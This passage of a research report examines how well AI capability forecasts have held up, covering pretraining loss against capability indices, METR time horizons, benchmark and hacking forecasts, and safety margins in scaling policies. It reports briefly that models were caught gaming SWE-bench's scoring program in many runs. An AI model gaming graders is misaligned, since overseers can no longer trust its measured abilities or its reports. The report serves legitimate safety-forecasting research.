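where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and σ the logistic curve. On a question with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance, a model with 1 has 73% and a model with 2 has 88%. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the ECI. The points have no meaning apart from such reference models, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale need not represent the same improvement as one at the top.

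Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also includes internal tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, sets these scores beside OpenAI's published losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in pretraining loss and by 22 points in ECI score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's own index gives nearly the same scores as Anthropic's for the two reasoning models, 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3 (90% interval 145.34 to 148.51). Anthropic's 149 for o3 is just above that interval, but the two-point difference is small compared with the 22-point gap. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points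 a year since the first reasoning models, so the 22-point gap represents about 19 months of frontier progress.

Ranking the four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, but it scored 12 points below o3. Loss was still informative when post-training was similar. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o uses long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored ten points higher. Among Anthropic's models, loss didn't reflect the differences in score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

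Loss largely misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the first of three drawbacks of using it as a measure. Techkoll quotes the explanation that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities, as measured by the ECI among others, while hardly changing loss. The second drawback is that developers can change the loss through how they train a model or the format of the test. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. The third drawback is that limits on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

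### When loss and the index moved separately

The two measures also changed pace at different times. The ECI frontier sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The loss began to fall steeply early in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, showed a matching break.

Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll describes. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length, and progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI said chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. OpenAI's models have relied on pretraining and on better use of output tokens to different degrees over time. Both raise scores on the ECI and the MCI, because these let models use output tokens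 flexibly. If gains from longer reasoning slowed as gains from pretraining arrived, scores could have kept rising at a steady rate. METR's notes receive less review than its reports, and the three researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

The sizes are hard to reconcile, though. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. If lower loss kept raising scores at that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year, four times what the frontier has recently gained from all sources. Longer reasoning would have had to become much less useful to cancel that out, and nobody has reported this. It seems more likely that a given fall in loss now adds fewer points than it did for that pair, or that part of the measured fall does not reflect general ability. The rate is also a crude estimate from one pair of models, and GPT-4.5 may have had better post-training.

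If METR's hypothesis is right, scores on benchmarks that limit how much a model can write or try should have begun to rise faster in early 2026. There is a hint in Epoch AI's 2026 analysis that such limits mattered at the earlier break, when reasoning models arrived. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI warns that WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which might be too little data to show a break. It also notes that the three faster measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. An acceleration in these areas may not extend to others, such as practical laboratory work.

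Ivanov's study estimates how the two sources of progress combine. It fitted the ECI scores of the 19 public reasoning models, which range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, to

ECI = A − B × loss + 6.9 × (years since January 2025),

where A and B are fitted numbers. The last term covers everything that improved apart from the base model's loss. It accounts for 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, or about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best public models improved. The formula fits well (R² = 0.90), so loss and release date together describe average ability closely. On these figures, a forecaster who knew a future model's loss but assumed that post-training would stand still would miss about seven points for each year ahead, and would forecast danger too late. Ivanov does not know whether the result carries over to closed frontier models, where companies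 may spend more on reinforcement learning.

A combined index can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, splits the ECI frontier by developer and finds that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up then, but their slope doubled in late 2025, a change about as large as OpenAI's. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, and doubts that AI coding assistance caused the second break. If so, a forecaster could have foreseen Anthropic's speed-up from the effect of reinforcement learning at OpenAI, an effect that neither company's loss curve would have shown.

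### Which abilities appear at which loss

An accurate forecast of a model's average ability doesn't identify the skills behind that average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Nobody can check a claim that broad, and companies may have made private forecasts, but the published record gives little reason to dispute it. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's programming results, but it used compute rather than loss. The link between a loss of about 0.76 and new mathematical results became public only after the results existed.

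The record therefore supports forecasting a planned run's loss when the developer knows the recipe and the scale. It gives much less support for forecasting when loss will reach a given level, because that depends on when researchers find better recipes or fix broken ones. If post-training stays roughly constant, loss also gives a usable estimate of average ability, but developers have to correct that estimate as post-training improves. There is no comparable record at the frontier for predicting a particular dangerous skill from average ability.

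Forecasters have since gotten another chance to try that step, because OpenAI's Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate METR measured after February, a developer would go from a loss of 0.76 to that range in about five to six months. Forecasters would have to publish a forecast that names those capabilities before a model reaches it.

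## Dated forecasts compared with what later models did

A forecast can be checked only if it names a capability, a level and a date. Few published forecasts of dangerous capabilities name all three. Those that do are recent, and most concern programming, AI research, hacking or help with biological weapons. Their errors are measured in percentage points or multiples, but developers plan protections in months, so it helps to convert the errors into time.

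### From release dates to benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted what the best AI agents would score in January 2026 on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. An agent scores 0 on RE-Bench if it does no better than the starting code, 1 if it matches human experts, and above 1 if it beats them.

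Their method takes two steps. The first is a straight line through the general ratings of frontier models, plotted against release date. The second is an S-shaped curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f).

The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The site converts these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. As with the equations of Ruan and colleagues, combining the line of frontier rating against date with the curve of score against rating gives a logistic curve, here of score against date. Fitting the line and curve separately can use more data than fitting the combined curve directly. Only the few frontier models determine the line, but any model with a rating and a score can help determine the curve of score against rating.

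Pimpale and colleagues tried six forecasting methods, each starting from either release date or training compute. Some used the Elo rating as an intermediate step, and some used the first principal component, the general-ability score that Ruan and colleagues had used. To backtest the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups.

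| Route | Typical error for frontier models |
|---|---|
| Date → principal component → score | 8.2 points |
| Date → rating → score | 9.5 points |
| Compute → principal component → score | 10.5 points |
| Compute → score | 11.9 points |
| Date → score | 12.5 points |
| Compute → rating → score | 19.7 points |

Date probably did well because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. It is also the only input forecasters always have. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 models and found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best route, through Elo ratings, for their real forecasts because nearly all public frontier models have a rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores.

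The backtest showed little about how the error would grow over a year, since some of its test windows covered only two months. It also relied on models from before long reasoning became common. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this change might make their forecasts of progress too slow, and Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the paper, adds that some of the researchers already thought so.

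They made separate forecasts for low and high effort. For low effort, they ran 17 models with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and stopped each attempt after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The high-effort forecasts also used the best published results. At the start, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the low-effort set-up and 62.2% in the best public one.

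### What the best systems scored

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists the best scores by any system at the end of 2025. These scores match the high-effort forecasts for the first two benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues made only a low-effort forecast for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at end of 2025 | Miss | Miss in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
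| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high | about 3 months too early |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low | about 6 months too late |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low | about 17 months too late |

The last column comes from the researchers' other forecasts, of when models would reach a fixed score. For Cybench, they expected 90% around December 2026. An S-curve through their forecasts of 66% in January and 90% in December reaches 82% in July 2026, six months after a real system reached that score. The same calculation is rougher for the other two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the two forecast points are only two months apart.

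The RE-Bench miss reflects both model progress and testers' effort. The forecast assumed that testers would do little to draw out the models' abilities, but the outcome was the best score anyone reported. Gemini 3 Pro achieved that score on five of the seven problems, so its score on the full set may differ. Even so, models matched the human experts about a year before the forecast date of December 2026. The researchers' 95% interval, August 2025 to May 2033, contained the outcome but was too wide to help a developer with scheduling.

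Cybench is the closest of the three to a dangerous skill, and its date forecast failed more clearly. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates to February 2026, scored at or near 100% on the 35 Cybench tasks that the company runs. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark. The forecast had predicted a score of 90% in December 2026, which was eight to ten months too late. Its 95% interval began in April 2026, so models reached 90% at or just before the start of the interval.

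The forecast date for a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 95.0%, so the forecast was close. But by then the benchmark had become a poor measure of programming skill, so a forecaster could predict the score correctly and still be wrong about the skill. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, Fable 5 scored 80.0% on the related SWE-bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% there, compared with 88.6% on Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, after auditing 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. METR had also caught o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gaming the scoring program in more than 30% of the runs it examined.

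The low-effort forecasts of 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench would mean little without a description of the set-up. To check them, someone would have to run the original simple set-up on the models of January 2026, because another definition of low effort could give a very different score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) starts with Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, which solved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified on average over 25 trials. It then applies nine common ways in which researchers test models less thoroughly, which together lower the score to 9.9%. That figure is an illustration, because six of the nine steps are estimates and only three rest on direct measurements from the benchmark.

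People made similar errors without a formula. The survey that Epoch AI scored had asked 421 forecasters to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench, close to those of Pimpale and colleagues and wrong in the same directions. The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench (1.1) and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the best system reached 72.6%.

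### Time horizons that doubled faster

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure for extrapolating progress by date. It works like AISI's measure for hacking but uses mostly software tasks and a success rate of 50%. METR fits a logistic curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of the time that skilled people took, and reads off the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A second fit, a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, gives the doubling time. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and d the doubling time, the forecast for t months later is

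H = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

In March 2025, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The best model then had a horizon of about one hour. Twenty months later, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and put the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours.

Starting from a horizon of one hour in March 2025, a doubling time of seven months would have given about 7 hours in November 2026, roughly a quarter of the reported 27 hours. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 27 hours in December 2027, 13 months late. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given 47 hours in November 2026, but that figure describes a more recent pace, which nobody could have known in March 2025. The actual growth over the twenty months was one doubling every 4.2 months.

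Part of the difference may come from changes in the tasks. METR replaced its first task set with a second, then introduced harder tasks in November 2026. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both earlier sets and found that each doubling on the first corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the second, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. On that estimate, a doubling time of seven months on the first set would be 5.8 months on the second, without any change in the models. Seven models are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models measured on both sets.

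ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested another weak point, the human completion times. METR uses the average time of successful human attempts and treats it as exact. This leaves out the people who failed, and for some tasks nobody succeeded, so METR had to estimate the time. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not change how quickly they double.

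At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level shifts a forecast date by only about four months. An error in the doubling time matters more because its effect grows with the length of the forecast. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, which might change the slope.

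Fitting a straight line to the logarithms also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A line fitted to models that were crossing the easy stretch will overestimate the underlying pace. This cannot explain the rapid growth since March 2025, which began at a time horizon of one hour, above the easy stretch.

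Time horizon estimates are least reliable for the longest tasks because there are so few of them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Modelling choices mattered more as models came to solve nearly every task in the set. The shape of the growth curve was also uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the same measurements. All four fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

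Two forecasts by one experienced forecaster illustrate this uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below 40. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

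Cotra's January forecast looks more accurate than her later revision, based on measurements from November 2026. The reported 27 hours would grow to about 35 by the end of December at METR's current rate, which is inside her original range. Reaching the 100 hours in her revision would take almost two more doublings in six weeks. The comparison isn't exact, since METR changed its tasks in between and companies may have stronger models that they have not released. But the February measurement that prompted the revision should not have moved the forecast very far, because it was a single surprising result from a nearly saturated test, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

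Forecasts of a sharp acceleration have also been wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reported having seen good arguments that large-scale reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, which did not happen. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025 up to then, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and a longer-run average of 210. Progress had sped up, but by much less than an eight-hour horizon would have required.

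A forecast can be right about a model's time horizon and still be a poor forecast of useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons at an 80% success rate with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam infers horizons from benchmark scores instead of using METR's direct measurements. Some of it also reflects the tasks, since *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November results, models still fell short of people on work that needed judgement and had no checkable answer.

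For safety, the gap matters most where an attacker's work is messy. Laboratory work lacks the quick feedback that hacking and METR's tasks give, so a forecast based on time horizons is more likely to be too early for biological dangers than for hacking.

### Hacking ahead of the trend

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could fix their software before others had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested Anthropic's claim of a leap in hacking ability. The researchers combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one score, using a method adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and drew a trend line through the scores of the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to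 5 months).

Nobody had published that trend line in advance, so this comparison does not test a forecast that someone actually made. A developer that had extended the trend would have expected this level of skill in about November 2026, seven months too late, at a time when protections were most needed. The error is similar to the six months by which Pimpale and colleagues missed on Cybench, although they used a different method and period.

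The older benchmarks could not have shown the full size of the jump because Mythos Preview got nearly everything right on Cybench and on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known software flaws. Its lead appeared mainly in newer, harder tests. One of these, CyScenarioBench, tests whether a model can complete an entire attack. Gemini 3 Pro never completed one, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2%.

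The comparison also depended on which version of the model people tested. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic released to its partners in April was much stronger. A trend based on release dates therefore leaves out the period when a capability exists only inside the company, even though theft or internal use could already do harm.

The seven-month figure applies to *exploiting* flaws, or writing code that uses a known weakness to break in. Epoch AI could not establish any jump in *finding* flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with the same funding. When Mythos Preview searched curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it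 found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The curl maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code. A forecaster who treated "cyber capability" as a single skill would have missed the difference between finding and exploiting flaws, which call for different protections.

AISI has tracked hacking skills since 2023, using progressively harder tests. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would take human professionals days. AISI had given the model network access and told it to attack, so the result shows its ability under favourable conditions. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that the British government now assesses hacking capabilities as doubling every four months, compared with an earlier estimate of eight. Over a year,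 capabilities would grow about 2.8 times at the earlier rate and 8 times at the later one. A forecast using the earlier rate would therefore predict eightfold growth a year late.

Some observers did not see Mythos Preview as a leap. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's main simulated network attack in at least one of ten attempts, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 had already come very close to finishing. The result can be seen as a leap or as steady progress, depending on the measure. The number of complete takeovers went from none to some within two months, while the average number of completed steps rose much more evenly. The average would have given earlier warning, as expected for a task in which every step must succeed.

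The token budget also affected how early the change became visible. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes AISI's results for the same simulation at budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Older models such as GPT-4o stopped improving early, while the newest models' scores rose steeply after the first million tokens. The later version of Mythos also solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

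### What people expected of dangerous skills

Forecasters in the 421-person survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models during 2025. OpenAI rated the risk in several areas as low, medium, high or critical. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast could not be scored.) The average squared gap between these medians and the outcomes was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

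Three questions are too few to show how good these forecasters are, but their reasons on the weapons question are informative. For the rating to rise to high, a model had to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models would not come up with truly new threats. But they also did not expect models to meet the second condition, which GPT-5.2 appears to have met. On Cybench, some forecasters assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, and others judged the tasks hard without extending the existing trend.

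Half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Even so, the group underestimated the two results closest to large-scale harm, the Cybench score and the weapons rating.

Specialists did no better on biology. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave future dates for an ability that models already had or soon reached. Epoch AI says both groups drastically underestimated how much models could help people with biology. They misjudged what models could already do as well as what they would do later. Biology experts do not necessarily know what the newest models can do, so showing a panel current test results before it forecasts could reduce the error.

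However, a company's risk rating is a less precise outcome than a test score. A developer may raise the rating because its tests can no longer rule out a danger, without having shown that the danger is real. Part of the forecasters' apparent error could therefore come from OpenAI's caution. This is less of a concern with Cybench, which scores a model on whether it retrieves a hidden string.

Forecasters who expect very fast progress have made the opposite error on programming, overestimating progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own development within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, finds that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was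 74.5%. Treating each prediction separately gives a higher average of 75%, partly because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

The group forecast time horizons more accurately. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of its forecasting model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve it originally displayed, which contained an error. The group considers its scenario's description of models as capable assistants to hackers, and its expectations about biological weapons, broadly on track. In this case, the hazardous skills arrived about when predicted, while the general programming score lagged.

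### Do forecasts run late?

For hazardous skills with a measurable result, most dated forecasts were too late, meaning models reached the predicted level sooner than expected. This was true of the Cybench forecasts, whether they came from a fitted curve or a survey, and of the trend in exploiting flaws and the experts' dates for biology. Some programming forecasts were too late and others too early, including those of several people who predicted sharp acceleration.

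The four misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they aren't independent. Both Cybench forecasts missed the same outcome, and the exploitation trend tracked related skills in overlapping models. At the strictest count, there are two separate cases, hacking and biology. If forecasts were as likely to be early as late, both would be late by chance a quarter of the time, compared with about 6% for four independent forecasts. All four also cover a period when developers rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, and one change of pace can make many forecasts late at once.

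The records come from few sources. Of the 71 substantive measurements that Costa collected, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, and the collection was about as diverse as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. A mistake in METR's tasks would therefore affect most public forecasts and most of the outcomes used to score them. People also choose which forecasts to write about after the outcomes are known, and surprising misses are more interesting to write about than unremarkable successes.

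There is still good reason to expect forecasts for hazardous skills in particular to predict capabilities later than they arrive, because the forecasts start from scores that testers often obtained with little effort, and other people will have put in much more by the target date. Pimpale and colleagues saw less difference between low and high effort on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified, and thought that far less work had gone into Cybench so far. Their Cybench forecast was too low. Their programming forecast was too high by a smaller margin, which fits with programming having already received much of that attention.

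Forecasts could start to err in the other direction. METR's first doubling time was too long because progress sped up afterwards, and a forecaster who now uses 3.6 months would be too early if progress slowed. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a 3.6-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 270 hours a year later, while a return to the older seven-month doubling time gives about 90. That is a difference of about a factor of three, or nearly a year of progress at the slower pace.

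## From a forecast to a safety margin

A developer that has forecast where a threshold lies still has to decide how much larger the next model may be before training stops for tests. The *step* is the ratio of the next model's effective compute to the current model's. The safety margin left after that step should depend on how wrong the forecast could be.

Errors in compute forecasts are multiplicative, so they are easiest to measure in powers of ten. A standard error of 0.4 in log₁₀ means the true threshold lies within a factor of 2.5 of the forecast about two times in three. In the invented model family from earlier, a two-point error in one test score caused roughly that much uncertainty.

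### Where the error comes from

Measurement noise comes from asking too few questions or making too few attempts. It halves each time a developer quadruples the number of questions or attempts, so it is the easiest error to reduce when tests take few resources to run.

Any error in the slope of the fitted curve has a larger effect the further the forecast extrapolates. Adding models to the fit reduces this error as long as the curve keeps its shape, and adding larger models reduces it faster. Training runs also differ by chance, and adding models does not reduce these differences for the run being forecast. Training several copies of a small model shows how large a margin to allow for this variation. The efficiency of a new model family is unknown until someone measures a model from it, and only the developer can train a small one early.

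Later elicitation is different because better tools, prompts and post-training mostly move the model closer to the threshold after the forecast. No test of a small model can measure the effect of a technique that nobody has invented yet.

The last source is the gap between a test score and real harm, and only studies of people can narrow it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack with and without a model's help. Such studies are noisy. Suppose 10% of 20 novices succeed alone and 30% of 20 others succeed with the model. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 12, so the study could not rule out that the model made no difference. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 120 people in each group.

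The first four errors are roughly independent, so their squares add. The sizes in this table are invented to show how they combine.

| Source of error | Standard error (log₁₀ of compute) | Do more small models or tests reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise | 0.10 | Yes |
| Distance of extrapolation | 0.20 | Yes, if the curve keeps its shape |
| Chance between runs | 0.15 | No |
| Efficiency of a new family | 0.30 | Only if they come from the new family |
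| Later elicitation | A shift towards danger | No |
| Gap between score and harm | Changes where the threshold should be | No |

Together the four numbers give a standard error of about 0.40. Eliminating both measurement noise and extrapolation error would lower it only to 0.34. Training one small model from the new family would cut the family error from 0.30 to 0.10 and lower the total to 0.29. On these figures, a developer with a limited budget should train a small version of the planned model before running more tests on old ones.

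### Working out the step

Suppose that a developer forecasts a threshold at 10^m times today's effective compute, with a standard error of s in log₁₀. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a step of k times crosses the threshold is

P = Φ((log₁₀ k + log₁₀ g − m) / s),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point, and g is the effect of unforeseen post-training gains, expressed as a multiple of compute. With no such gains, g is 1.

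If the threshold is forecast at ten times today's compute, m is 1. After a fourfold increase in compute, the forecast threshold is still 2.5 times higher. With s at 0.4, that gap is one standard error, so the chance of having crossed the threshold is about 16%.

| Step | Chance of crossing, no later gains | Chance of crossing, gains worth 5× compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (today's model) | 0.6% | 23% |
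| 1.17× | 1% | 28% |
| 2× | 4% | 50% |
| 4× | 16% | 77% |

A developer who accepts a 1% chance of crossing the threshold can therefore increase compute by a factor of only about 1.17, even though the forecast puts the threshold at ten times today's compute. To increase compute fourfold at the same risk, the developer would need a forecast of 34 times today's compute, or 170 times if it expected a fivefold gain from post-training. A fivefold gain is not extreme, since most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more. With the threshold forecast at ten times today's compute, a gain of that size would also give today's model a 23% chance of crossing it without further scaling.

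The right limit on risk depends on the cost of delay and the damage from crossing the threshold unprotected. If delaying a model costs $2 billion and an unprotected crossing causes $200 billion of damage, proceeding without delay is worthwhile only if the chance of crossing is below 1%. If only one unprotected crossing in ten leads to that damage, the limit rises to 10%. Few developers could estimate these figures well. The developer also bears the cost of delay, while most of the damage falls on other people.

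Fixed steps also become riskier as the threshold gets nearer. Suppose the developer in the example keeps doubling its compute, and perfect tests find nothing dangerous after each doubling. The chance that the next doubling crosses the threshold rises from 4% to 12%, then 29%, then 49%. A rule that requires a test after every fourfold increase therefore gives much less protection near the threshold, so the steps between tests should shrink as the developer approaches it.

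A forecast's bias matters as well as its scatter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's current rules on catastrophic risk, illustrates with a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a forecast that is six months late, like those for Cybench, overestimates the effective compute needed to reach the threshold by a factor of three. Correcting for this would move the example's threshold from 10 times today's compute to 3.3 times, and raise the chance that a fourfold step crosses it from 16% to 58%.

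### The rules that companies wrote

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic compared writing rules for models that nobody had built to "building the airplane while flying it". But it still promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It also planned a sixfold buffer.

If a sixfold buffer means that the threshold is forecast to lie at six times today's compute, a fourfold increase in compute leaves a factor of 1.5 for forecast error. With a standard error of 0.4 orders of magnitude, that increase would cross the threshold 33% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, Anthropic would have needed forecasts with a standard error of 0.11 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.3. No published forecast of a dangerous skill has been shown to be that accurate.

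The buffer was also meant to reduce the need to withdraw models already on sale. Anthropic expected that, with the buffer, it would seldom have to withdraw a model that turned out to be more capable than its tests had suggested. This passage of the 2023 policy is quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval for post-training gains from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, another LessWrong post, criticises the change as a weakening. Under the new wording, the company would "routinely" check whether a full assessment was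 due, and the post argues for a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company's testers had fallen significantly short of drawing out its models' full abilities, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken them across. That distance acted as a safety margin, but this kind of protection lasts only while models stay far from the thresholds.

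Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) based its fourfold trigger on effective compute, which it defined by a pretrained model's performance. Anthropic planned to track this on threshold-related data, such as code and science, during pretraining. It had no way to convert post-training gains into compute, so it left them out of the measure and used elapsed time for them instead. This approach could miss fast post-training progress. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so a trigger of this kind would have treated them as nearly the same model.

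When a full assessment was due, testers also had to forecast how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round. Anthropic called these forecasts informal and hoped to improve them until they could "be relied upon for risk judgments". If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. This uses the same logic as the shrinking steps in the example, but Anthropic left the size of the reduced step to the officer's judgement.

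Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since 8 July contains no fixed compute trigger. The company now publishes a Risk Report on its public models and the riskiest internal ones every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

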